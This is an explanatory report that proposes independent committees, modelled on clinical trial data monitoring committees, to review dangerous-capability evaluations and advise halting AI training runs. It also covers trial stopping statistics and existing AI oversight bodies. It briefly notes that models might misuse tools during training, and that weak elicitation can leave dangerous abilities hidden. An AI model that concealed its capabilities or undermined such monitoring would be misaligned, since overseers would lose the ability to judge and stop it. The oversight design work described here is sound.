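# Clinical trial data monitoring committees and stopping rules as a model for halting AI training runs

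## Data monitoring committees and AI training runs

A data monitoring committee (DMC) is a small group of outside experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. They advise the sponsor (the company or agency that runs and pays for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop it. Some trials call this group a data and safety monitoring board. Large trials of treatments for heart disease, cancer and HIV have relied on these committees for decades.

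The companies that build the most capable AI models train them for months, test them along the way and decide for themselves whether to continue. An independent committee that did a DMC's job for a training run, called a "monitoring committee" here, is hypothetical. A DMC can only recommend stopping a trial, and the sponsor decides, so the most direct equivalent would be a committee that advised a halt and depended on the developer to carry it out.

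### Why someone looks at a trial early

A trial of a new drug usually compares two groups of patients, called arms. One arm gets the drug and the other gets a placebo (an inactive copy) or the existing treatment. The investigators assign patients to the arms at random, so the two groups should be alike at the start, and the drug is the likely cause of any large difference at the end. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting what, which keeps their hopes from affecting the care doctors give or the symptoms patients report. The investigators choose an endpoint beforehand, such as death or a heart attack, and follow the patients until enough have reached it to give a reliable answer.

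A clinical trial can take years, and results accumulate throughout. If the drug is killing people, its arm may have more deaths than the placebo arm long before the planned finish. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006), in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, call it a moral obligation to find this out as early as possible. The same applies to a drug that works much better than expected, because patients on placebo are going without it. This is the reason for interim looks, which are planned analyses of the results before a trial has finished.

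Early trial results vary widely because they come from few patients, and each extra look raises the chance of mistaking a fluke for an effect. People who know the interim results also behave differently. *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets, 2002) describes doctors who hear that one arm is ahead and become reluctant to enrol more patients or to keep their patients on the other treatment. A sponsor who sees that the drug does little for the main endpoint but more for a secondary one might be tempted to swap the two.

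Ellenberg and colleagues describe an HIV trial from the early 1990s in which early results were badly misleading. Trial 002 of the Community Programs for Clinical Research in AIDS, a government-funded network in the United States, compared the drugs didanosine (ddI) and zalcitabine (ddC) in 467 patients whom the standard drug had not helped. Doctors then regarded ddI as the first choice for these patients, and the trial tested whether ddC was roughly as good. Investigators planned to follow the patients until 243 of them had either died or shown disease progression.

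In August 1991 the DMC saw 19 such events on ddI and 39 on ddC, about a quarter of the planned total. The p-value was 0.009, so a gap at least this large would occur less than one time in a hundred if the drugs were equally good. The protocol required far stronger evidence to stop that early, and the DMC recommended continuing. The gap then shrank at every meeting: 50 events on ddI against 66 on ddC in November, 77 against 91 the following February, and 130 each in August 1992, when the committee recommended ending the trial as planned. In the final count ddC was slightly ahead, with 152 events to 157 for ddI and 88 deaths to 100.

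Ellenberg and colleagues think the trial would very likely have stopped if the first results had become widely known. They add that even without publication, the company whose drug was ahead might have withdrawn from the trial and taken the data to the regulator. That risk is a large part of the case for keeping interim results from the sponsor, which has the most money at stake.

The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives another reason for keeping interim results from the sponsor. Its draft guidance for industry, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), points out that a sponsor who has not seen the results can still change the trial in response to relevant outside news. If the sponsor has seen them, others may suspect that the results drove the change.

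### From the Greenberg Report to the 2024 draft

The Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling patients in 1965, was one of the first trials with outside overseers. It compared five drugs that alter blood fats with placebo in 8,341 people who had had a heart attack, at 53 clinical sites. A Policy Board of scientists with no part in the trial advised its government sponsor, the National Heart Institute. The institute was unsure how best to organise so large a trial, so it asked a committee led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg for advice.

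The 1967 Greenberg Report called a board of senior scientists who contribute no data to the trial "almost essential". It also called for a mechanism to end a trial early if the data answered the question sooner than expected, if the trial could not achieve its aims, or if scientific advances had made it out of date.

The project's investigators saw the outcome data as they came in until April 1968. The Policy Board then recommended withholding the data from them and giving the regular review to a new Safety Monitoring Committee. By later standards that committee was barely independent. DeMets and colleagues list its first members as staff of the institute and the data centre, the chairman of the trial's steering committee, the director of the centre that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. Other outside experts joined later. Restricted access to the data thus came before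 full independence, and formal statistical boundaries came after both had begun. *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, a review of work at the heart institute, traces the institute's research on sequential analysis, the statistics of data examined repeatedly as they arrive, to the Greenberg Report's call for periodic review.

Other parts of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, developed their own monitoring systems. Drug companies used DMCs more widely from the 1990s. The FDA links this to new statistical methods that let companies plan interim analyses without raising the overall rate of false positives. It says these analyses became routine and companies relied on DMCs to help with them.

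FDA issued its first full guidance on DMCs in March 2006. Its draft revision of February 2024 lists what had changed since then. DMCs had spread to trials of modest size, some now oversaw a drug's whole development programme, and their charters (the documents that fix a committee's members, powers and procedures) had grown longer and more detailed. The draft was neither final nor in effect when Advarra, a company that sells services to trial sponsors, published its undated commentary *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

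### Which trials have a DMC, and what it can recommend

FDA regulations require a DMC only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent beforehand. For other trials the agency only offers advice, and it strongly recommends a DMC when patients are at risk of death or serious harm such as a heart attack or stroke. Part of the reason is that some harms are hard to recognise case by case. A single case of a rare blood disorder may point to the drug, but in a trial of elderly people some patients would have had heart attacks anyway, so only a comparison of the arms can show an excess.

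Who monitors a trial depends roughly on its phase. *Guidelines for data and safety monitoring for clinical trials* (Dixon, Freedman and colleagues, 2006) reports that most phase III trials, the large ones meant to settle whether a treatment works, have a DMC. Phase II trials mostly have a partly independent committee. In phase I, where a few people receive a treatment to establish its safety and dose, the research team usually does the monitoring itself. FDA warns that a DMC may be of little value in a trial that enrols patients quickly and follows them only briefly, because the trial is over before the committee can act. If sponsors consider a DMC critical in such a trial, the agency suggests building in pauses, for instance before each dose increase.

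Most often a DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend:

- stopping because of harm
- stopping because the benefit is already clear
- stopping for futility, meaning that the trial is unlikely to show a benefit if it continues
- changing the trial, for example by lowering a dose, dropping an arm or excluding patients at particular risk
- suspending enrolment or treatment until someone has resolved an uncertainty.

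The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, though it allows exceptions, such as when a side effect emerges while the drug also appears to be working.

The sponsor makes the final decision on all of these. According to the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), which publishes advice on running trials, a sponsor and DMC that disagree should first try to reach a resolution. If they fail, the sponsor decides, but it should then send its decision and reasons, together with the DMC's written recommendations, to the regulators and to the ethics boards responsible for the patients. Those bodies may act independently, so the DMC's advice can still have an effect if the sponsor rejects it.

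### What happens in a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. A training run sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large dataset, which can take tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, an automatic check or a human rater scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

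During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at a given moment. Training can resume from the latest checkpoint after a hardware failure, and staff can test a checkpoint long before the run ends. Many of these tests track ordinary progress. Others evaluate dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The results of these evaluations depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full capability. A checkpoint that fails a hacking task when simply asked to do it may pass with better tools and more attempts.

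A model can do damage before its release if thieves copy it, staff use it inside the company, or it misuses its tools during training. Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and commit the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, when a model reaches one. The company's own staff run most of the evaluations, sometimes with help from outside testers it has given access, and its executives decide whether training continues. OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 also came about this way.

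The main parts of a trial match those of a training run unevenly:

| Clinical trial | Training run |
|---|---|
| Patients, who agree to take part and bear the risk | **No counterpart.** The model is the thing under test, and the people at risk are mostly outside the run and have not agreed to it |
| Arms, which chance makes comparable | **No counterpart.** A run normally produces one model; an older model or an earlier checkpoint offers only a rough comparison |
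| Endpoint, such as death or a heart attack | Partial: a score on an evaluation, which stands in for harm that has not yet happened |
| Interim look | Evaluation of a checkpoint |
| Sponsor | The AI developer |
| Regulator, which can halt a trial and decides whether the drug goes on sale | **No counterpart for the run itself.** Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a permit to train a model |

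### Independence, boundaries and access

A DMC differs from other advisers in combining independence, stopping boundaries set in advance and unblinded access to interim results. FDA treats members as independent when they have no other role in the trial and no significant connection with the sponsor apart from their pay for serving. A stopping boundary is a value set in advance for each interim look, and a result that crosses it is a reason to stop. Unblinded access means seeing the results for each arm of the trial when others may not. FDA counts results as unblinded even when the arms are labeled only A and B. A training run has no arms, so the equivalent access would mean seeing the evaluation results and, where necessary, being able to test the checkpoint itself.

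Each property has a weakness that the others help to correct. Ethics boards, which must approve a trial before it starts, are independent but generally see only pooled results. If 30 of 1,000 patients have had heart attacks, the board cannot tell whether 15 were in each arm or 25 were taking the drug. Before 1968, the investigators of the Coronary Drug Project had full access to the outcomes but also a personal stake in the trial.

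Outsiders with access to all the data can still make bad decisions if they haven't agreed on a standard beforehand. The DMC in the HIV trial saw a twofold difference between drugs for a deadly disease, and patients and doctors were desperate for a better drug. But its criterion had been set before anyone knew which drug would lead. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries also restrain early stopping, because they require far stronger evidence at early looks than at late ones.

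A stopping boundary still needs people to apply it. It covers only the outcomes its designers anticipated, and trials produce others. It may also measure only benefit or only harm, whereas a committee that sees both can weigh them. For example, a drug can cause more bleeding than the placebo and still save lives. DeMets and colleagues collected 29 accounts of monitored trials and concluded that no single rule could replace a committee's judgement.

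Requiring independence also reduces a DMC's expertise, because the researchers who know a field best have usually worked with the companies active in it. FDA cautions that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude these researchers. Access to the full data partly compensates for the lost expertise. So does a charter that the DMC and the sponsor both accept before the first interim look, because the outside members then know what to look for. The sponsor will also find it harder to dismiss a recommendation based on a boundary it has already accepted.

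## Choosing the committee and writing its charter

The sponsor pays the members of the DMC that reviews its trial and usually appoints them, sometimes together with the steering committee, the group of investigators and sponsor staff that manages the trial. The DMC's independence therefore depends on rules about who may serve, what else members may earn, who prepares the figures they see and how members can lose their seats. The sponsor and the members settle most of these rules in the charter before the first interim analysis.

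### Who sits on a DMC

FDA advises sponsors to appoint clinicians who know the disease and a biostatistician who knows the methods planned for the trial. Some members should have served on a DMC before and some should know the agency's requirements, and the chair typically needs both kinds of experience. For a trial with unusually high risks or broad public health consequences, the agency suggests considering a medical ethicist. CTTI says patient advocates, pharmacologists and toxicologists may also belong on the committees of some trials.

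FDA's draft doesn't specify how many members a DMC should have. DMCs typically have three to seven, and the charter records the size. The charter also defines the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid recommendation. FDA wants the quorum to require certain disciplines as well as a minimum number of members, which prevents a committee from deciding on a statistical boundary while its only statistician is away.

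A monitoring committee for a training run would need a different mix of members from a clinical trial's data monitoring committee (DMC). Few people are expert in both hacking and biological weapons, so it would need a specialist in each. It would also need someone who knows how to elicit a model's abilities, because a low score may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. A statistician would still be useful, since the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Someone who has served on a DMC would also be useful, because they have had to advise whether an expensive trial should continue when its results were incomplete.

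### Conflicts of interest

FDA asks sponsors to check candidates for financial and intellectual conflicts of interest. A financial conflict is an interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect. The rule against financial ties to the sponsor extends to its direct competitors, because a competitor's consultant might gain if the trial failed. An intellectual conflict is a strong known view about the treatment, which usually rules a candidate out. The charter should also explain how the sponsor will find out whether a member sits on the DMC for a competing product.

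CTTI is more lenient about past connections with the sponsor, accepting that senior researchers will often have had some. If the connection was minor, such as having served several years earlier on a DMC for another of the sponsor's products, the member need only disclose it to the sponsor and the other members. Members should report any new connection at every meeting, and may have to resign over it.

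The financial rule would carry over to AI easily, and would exclude anyone who works for a frontier developer, consults for one or still owns shares in one. The rule on strong views would be much harder to apply, because many people who understand the risks of advanced AI have said publicly whether developers should slow down. Excluding all of them would leave few candidates who had thought about the subject for long. A narrower rule would exclude only people who already believe that the run in question should stop, or should continue, whatever the evaluations find.

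### The VIGOR trial

VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), is a well-known case of a monitoring board with a conflict of interest. Merck, the drug's maker, ran the trial in 1999 and early 2000 to find out whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems than an older painkiller, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part, half on each drug. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer of these problems but more heart attacks.

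In 2006 National Public Radio reported on the board's meetings, using documents from lawsuits against Merck. By 1 November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand if the two drugs were equally risky. The board found the trend worrying but the numbers small, and let the trial continue. In December the risk on rofecoxib was still about twice as high. The board again recommended continuing, and asked Merck to draw up a plan for analysing the heart results before the trial ended.

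The chair disclosed in February 2000, after both meetings, that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. He also agreed, around the time the trial ended, to consult for Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. The statistician who prepared the board's unblinded comparisons was a Merck employee.

None of this proves that money influenced the board. Its members could reasonably have suspected that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts, which is how Merck later explained the difference. Still, boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and this evidence was stronger than the early gap in the HIV trial of ddI and ddC. Because of the shares and the contract, nobody can be sure that the board weighed it impartially. In September 2004 the board of another rofecoxib trial recommended stopping because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck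 withdrew the drug.

VIGOR suggests that a charter should require members to disclose their holdings before the first meeting and to accept no new work from the sponsor until well after the trial. The charter should also set a boundary for serious harms outside the main endpoint, so that members don't have to invent a standard when a harm appears.

### The separate statistician and the charter

A DMC normally works with two statisticians, one of whom is a voting member. The other, whom FDA calls the independent statistician, prepares the interim reports and presents them in closed session but is not a member. FDA thinks a trial's integrity is safest when this person is independent of both the sponsor and the DMC and takes no part in discussions about changing the trial. FDA also wants the statistician to know the trial in detail, which takes an outsider time.

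CTTI recommends that the group preparing the reports receive regular transfers of all the data by arm from the beginning of the trial. The group can then answer the committee's questions between meetings. CTTI would let members request an extra analysis or an unscheduled meeting without notifying the sponsor, because the request alone could reveal that the results had alarmed them.

In a training run, the people who run the evaluations would do the trial statistician's job, but with more influence over the results. A model's dangerous ability may stay hidden if the elicitation is poor, whereas a patient's heart attack happens whether or not the statistician is looking for it. A developer's own staff could therefore produce a reassuring result without falsifying anything, just by ending the elicitation early. An outside group that ran some evaluations itself, or repeated a sample of the developer's,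 would reduce that risk.

Either the sponsor or the DMC can draft the charter. FDA wants every member to agree to it in writing before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It should contain at least:

- the criteria for choosing members, and the procedure for finding conflicts of interest
- the procedure for adding or removing members or disbanding the committee, including how the sponsor will tell the agency and explain why
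- the schedule of meetings, who may attend each part and what counts as a quorum
- the planned analyses, including those for particular safety concerns
- the arrangements for keeping interim results confidential.

CTTI recommends that charters be short, flexible and free of jargon. It also advises the DMC to send its recommendations to leaders with the authority to act on them, not to the people running the trial. In 2005 the DAMOCLES Study Group, a British research project on trial monitoring, published a template charter in which the trial's organisers state whether the committee is advisory (it recommends) or executive (it decides). Under the FDA and CTTI advice, the committee only recommends.

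FDA lets the charter set the rules for removing members and asks only that the sponsor report a removal and the reasons for it. The reporting requirement probably deters most sponsors, because a company that dismissed its DMC halfway through a trial would later have to ask the same agency to trust the results. An AI developer does not need a regulator's approval to sell a model in the United States, so the same requirement would deter it much less. A charter for a training run would have to prohibit dismissal outright.

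### Who oversees the AI developers now

By late 2026 the large developers had or had promised several bodies to oversee safety. They can be compared by who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they can stop a training run.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), decisions may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees that group. The Foundation is a non-profit that controls the company and owns a large stake in it. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

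The committee depends on what OpenAI's staff find and report, and management can reorganise those staff. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. A DMC has some protection against such changes because its charter names the statistical group that will supply its reports.

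Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they have no financial interest in the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive directly. To halt a training run, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

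The trust's majority on the board has not been fully secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board as of 7 October 2026. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check who could dissolve the trust or how.

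Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) found in the filing that the trust would keep its majority and that the seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee, and the company is using the exemption to put its president on that committee.

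The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term that he has told federal agencies to use for AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

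1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training as well as after release
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work, much as internal auditors do in a bank
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and about a page long. The National Law Review notes that it has no standards for the auditors' qualifications or independence, no required testing method and no duty to publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House announced after meeting the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to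 form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer. In September 2026, shortly before the accord, Anthropic committed to giving them permanent, employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. They would see more of a training run than an auditor who visited once a year. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), their weakness is that they can ask questions, warn and publish but cannot stop anything.

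| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC (in a trial) | Sponsor, sometimes with the steering committee | Sponsor | Depends on the charter; the sponsor explains a removal to the regulator | Recommends only |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI or its Foundation | Foundation's board | Oversees safety decisions; its stated power is to delay a release |
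| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees have no financial interest in the company | Other trustees, when a one-year term ends | Indirect: can replace most directors |
| Internal team under the accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Checks controls and has problems fixed |
| Outside auditor under the accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Reports only |
| Board committee under the accord | Developer's board | Developer | Developer's board | Has problems fixed; no stated duty to halt a run |
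| Embedded evaluators | Developer, by agreement | No separate funding in Anthropic's plan | Developer, by ending the agreement | Can warn and publish |

A DMC does no better than most of these bodies on the table's four questions, but it has three advantages the table leaves out: both sides accepted the stopping boundary in advance, the committee sees results by arm that the sponsor has not seen, and a regulator can read the whole record afterwards. The AI bodies lack at least one of these, and usually all three. Anthropic's trust is better protected from the company than any DMC is from its sponsor, but its main power is to choose directors, which is a slow way to respond to an evaluation result.

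### A supervisor with the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* proposes something stronger than a DMC and compares it to bank supervisors, whom Anthropic had also cited as a model for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each frontier developer to have an independent team with three advantages that bank supervisors have: the bank does not control their pay, they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

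The money would come from a pooled fund that all participating developers contribute to, so that no company pays its own supervisors. An independent body would run the fund. The paper's outline limits each contributor to 20% of the body's budget, so the body would need at least five contributors. It also requires two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgement.

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the developer's board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person would have the power to stop the developer from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

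Rosenbacke and colleagues do not expect a developer to accept this alone, because it might lose its place to competitors. They propose that each developer first publish who holds which powers, how long its models take to build, and how long an independent check takes. The power to stop would come later, through a contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed, and eventually through law. The contract would also need to set the evidence required for a stop, provide a fast right of appeal, and allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

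The proposal deals with pay and dismissal better than any existing arrangement, but of the three actions, one comes before training and the other two concern what happens to a model once it exists. It includes no power to halt a run already under way if a checkpoint does unexpectedly well on a dangerous task, which is the kind of situation that interim looks in clinical trials are designed for.

The independent body is also not well suited to its job. The paper's outline describes five to seven people who read developers' public answers about who holds control, and who specifically do not evaluate models. Yet they would receive the most serious disputes and have to decide whether to prolong an emergency stop. They would need advice from people who had seen the evaluation results, and a monitoring committee could provide it.

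Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposal with a list of fifty older ways of checking power. One is registering medical trials in advance, which stops researchers from changing the criterion for success after seeing the results. Another is the stock exchange circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall to a level fixed beforehand. The list does not include DMCs, although a DMC combines both ideas by having outsiders apply a criterion fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the examples are illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in the way they recommend.

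The entry on auditors concludes from the collapse of Enron, whose auditor earned millions from the company, that whoever pays a checker controls it. DMCs would have complicated that lesson. VIGOR is consistent with it, but Merck also paid for the later trial whose board recommended stopping, and that recommendation ended sales of a very profitable drug. Payment by the sponsor is a risk that other rules can reduce, though a pooled fund would reduce it further.

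### Finding people without ties

Clinical trials have used DMCs for decades, but staffing them is still difficult. CTTI considers the pool of candidates too small, and it thinks the work is too complex to learn only by doing it. It encourages every DMC to include at least one first-time member and to admit that person to the closed sessions. It also wants professional societies to keep lists of experienced members and their expertise.

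The pool of independent committee candidates is likely to be smaller for AI than for clinical trials. Most people who have trained a frontier model did so at a handful of companies, and many were paid partly in shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people able to supervise a developer have often worked for one or will later do so. They suggest fixed terms, public declarations of interest and a waiting period before anyone on the supervising team can take a job with the developer.

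CTTI's tolerance of minor ties from several years ago would help less in AI than in medicine. Someone who left an AI developer five years ago has never worked on a model like those now in training, whereas a cardiologist's ability to recognise a heart attack would not be out of date after the same interval. A useful waiting period for AI would have to be shorter, perhaps a year, and members would have to sell any shares before joining.

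The committee may also need fewer insiders than expected. The clinicians on a DMC know the disease and its complications but do not need to know how to manufacture the drug. Similarly, a biosecurity specialist from a public health laboratory can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon without knowing how the developer trained the model. Only the elicitation seat and the outside group that runs the evaluations require recent experience with frontier models.

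One committee could serve several developers, as some DMCs oversee a whole programme of trials. That would make better use of the few people available. But a shared committee would see the confidential results of direct competitors, and developers might refuse to cooperate unless its members accepted strict limits on their later employment. The accord will soon show whether there are enough qualified people, because its six signatories have all promised to hire outside auditors by the same date.

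### A specimen charter for a training run

This sample charter adapts the headings that FDA and CTTI recommend for trials. It keeps the DMC's advisory role and adds stronger rules on pay and dismissal. The numbers are illustrative, and the annexes would contain the technical detail.

**Charter of the monitoring committee for training run [name]**

1. Purpose. The committee reviews evaluation results during the run and recommends whether the developer should continue, change, pause or stop it. The developer makes the decision.
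2. Members. Five members vote: a chair who has served on a DMC or a similar safety board, a statistician, a specialist in elicitation, a cybersecurity specialist and a biosecurity specialist. A trainee attends all sessions without a vote.
3. Independence. Members do not work for the developer or a direct competitor, have not done so in the past year, and own no shares in either. They declare older ties before appointment and new ones at every meeting. They accept no other payment from the developer until two years after the run ends.
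4. Pay. Members receive a fixed daily fee. Before training starts, the developer deposits the committee's full budget with an outside trustee, who pays the members whatever they recommend.
5. Removal. The developer cannot dismiss a member or disband the committee during the run. The other members may remove someone by majority vote for an undeclared conflict, incapacity or repeated absence, and must send their reasons to the independent committee of the developer's board.
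6. Evaluation group. An outside group, approved by the committee, runs or repeats the evaluations and writes the reports. Nobody in the group helps to train the model. Its leader attends every meeting without a vote.
7. Boundaries. Annex A lists the evaluation for each capability threshold, the result that crosses the boundary and the minimum effort for elicitation. The developer and all members sign it before training starts. Nobody may loosen a boundary after the committee has seen results.
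8. Meetings. The committee meets before training starts and then at the points listed in Annex B. Any two members may call another meeting or request further tests without telling the developer.
9. Quorum. Four members, including the statistician and the specialist in the ability under discussion.
10. Confidentiality. Annex C lists who may see which results, and when.
11. Recommendations. The committee decides by majority and records any dissent. It sends its recommendation in writing to [named executive], who has the authority to halt the run and does not manage the team training the model.
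12. Disagreement. The executive replies in writing within one working day. An executive who intends to reject the recommendation must first meet the committee. If they still disagree, the executive decides, signs a statement of reasons and sends it, with the recommendation, to the independent committee of the board and the outside auditor.
13. Records. The evaluation group keeps the minutes and the data behind each report. When the developer releases or abandons the model, it publishes the committee's recommendations and its own responses, leaving out only details that would help someone misuse the model.

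## Setting stopping boundaries in a clinical trial

Statisticians set stopping boundaries with group sequential methods, so called because the analyses take place after each new group of patients or events instead of after every patient. The best-known methods date from 1971 to 1983.

### Why looking five times raises the error rate

In an invented trial of a heart drug, half the patients take the drug, half take a placebo, and the trial ends when 500 have died. The DMC meets after every 100 deaths, which makes four interim looks and a final analysis. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to come from either arm, like a coin toss. After 100 deaths, the counts in the two arms will usually differ a little by chance. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the number of deaths, which is 10.

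The z-statistic is the observed difference divided by that standard deviation. If 60 patients have died on placebo and 40 on the drug, the difference is 20 deaths and z is 20/10 = 2. When a drug has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers commonly declare an effect when z is outside that range. Declaring an effect that does not exist is a type I error. Alpha is the probability of this error that the trial's designers accept, here 5%.

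The 5% applies to a single analysis. A DMC that looked five times and stopped as soon as z passed 1.96 would make the error more often, because luck would have five opportunities to mislead it. The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much more often in 1969. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, a standard textbook, give these values for equally spaced looks:

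| Number of looks | Chance of a type I error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

The error becomes almost certain only after a very large number of looks. Early looks add most of the risk. In a trial with eight equally spaced looks, the first four together carry the same risk of error as a whole trial with four equally spaced looks.

Unequal spacing between looks can make the problem worse. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, gives the example of one look after 10 patients and another after 10,000. The first 10 patients make almost no difference to the second result, so the two looks are nearly independent and the chance of at least one error is about 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Five looks with the worst possible spacing would give 22.6%.

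McPherson showed in 1974 that testing at the 5% level at each of ten looks at the data produces an overall false-positive rate of nearly 20%, and that lowering the threshold to 1.07% at each look brings the rate back to 5%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that he also wanted trial protocols to state the number and timing of the looks in advance.

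### How each look is related to the next

In the invented trial, the drug's lead at the second look is its lead at the first plus any change over the next 100 deaths, so a high z-statistic at one look makes a high one at the next more likely. The information fraction is the share of the trial's planned statistical information collected so far. In a trial that counts deaths, this is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned, and in one that measures blood pressure, it is usually the number of patients measured divided by the number planned. If s and t are the information fractions at two looks, with s the earlier, the correlation between their z-statistics is √(s/t).

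The correlation between the first and second looks of the invented trial is √(0.2/0.4), or 0.71. Between the fourth look and the final analysis it is 0.89, because the fourth look includes four-fifths of the final data. Statisticians can use these correlations to calculate the total chance that a useless drug will cross a set of boundaries, or to find boundaries that hold that chance to 5%. The same correlations apply to trials that compare averages, percentages or survival times, so one set of boundaries works for many diseases.

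The calculation depends on every look adding new data about the same fixed effect. A drug with no effect meets this condition throughout the trial. If a drug takes a year to start working, the boundaries still limit type I errors, but a forecast from the early results will underestimate its eventual effect. The z-statistic is unreliable in very small groups. For a look at five patients per arm, the University of Washington course recommends converting the boundary to a p-value and using a test designed for small samples.

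### The Pocock, Haybittle–Peto and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

The table gives the z-value needed to stop the invented trial at each look, with an overall alpha of 5%. The number in brackets is the smallest difference in deaths between the arms that reaches that z-value.

| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.41 (26) | 3.00 (30) | 4.56 (46) |
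| 2 | 200 | 2.41 (36) | 3.00 (44) | 3.23 (46) |
| 3 | 300 | 2.41 (42) | 3.00 (52) | 2.63 (46) |
| 4 | 400 | 2.41 (50) | 3.00 (60) | 2.28 (46) |
| 5 (final) | 500 | 2.41 (54) | 1.96 (44) | 2.04 (46) |

Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same z-value at every look. It makes early stopping easiest, but the final analysis must also pass 2.41 instead of 1.96. A drug that finished with a z-statistic of 2.2 would therefore fail, though it would have succeeded in a trial with no interim looks. By 2006, according to Proschan and colleagues, Pocock was advising against the method, though some people still used it to monitor safety. SAS's software manual, *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, notes that a Pocock trial can stop on relatively weak evidence, which may not persuade doctors to change their practice.

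Haybittle proposed the simplest method in 1971. The DMC stops the trial early only if z reaches 3, and the final analysis uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96. The interim boundary is so high that the interim looks add only slightly to the type I error. A stricter version removes this excess by requiring a p-value below 0.001 at each of the four interim looks and below 0.046 at the end. This version works for any spacing of the looks and any statistical test.

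Because the Haybittle–Peto boundary drops suddenly at the end, a drug can be declared effective at the final analysis even though the evidence since the previous look was unfavourable. Suppose the drug leads by 58 deaths at the fourth look. Its z-statistic is 2.9, so the trial continues. During the last 100 deaths, 57 patients die on the drug and 43 on placebo. The lead falls to 44 and z to 1.97, which is now enough to declare the drug effective.

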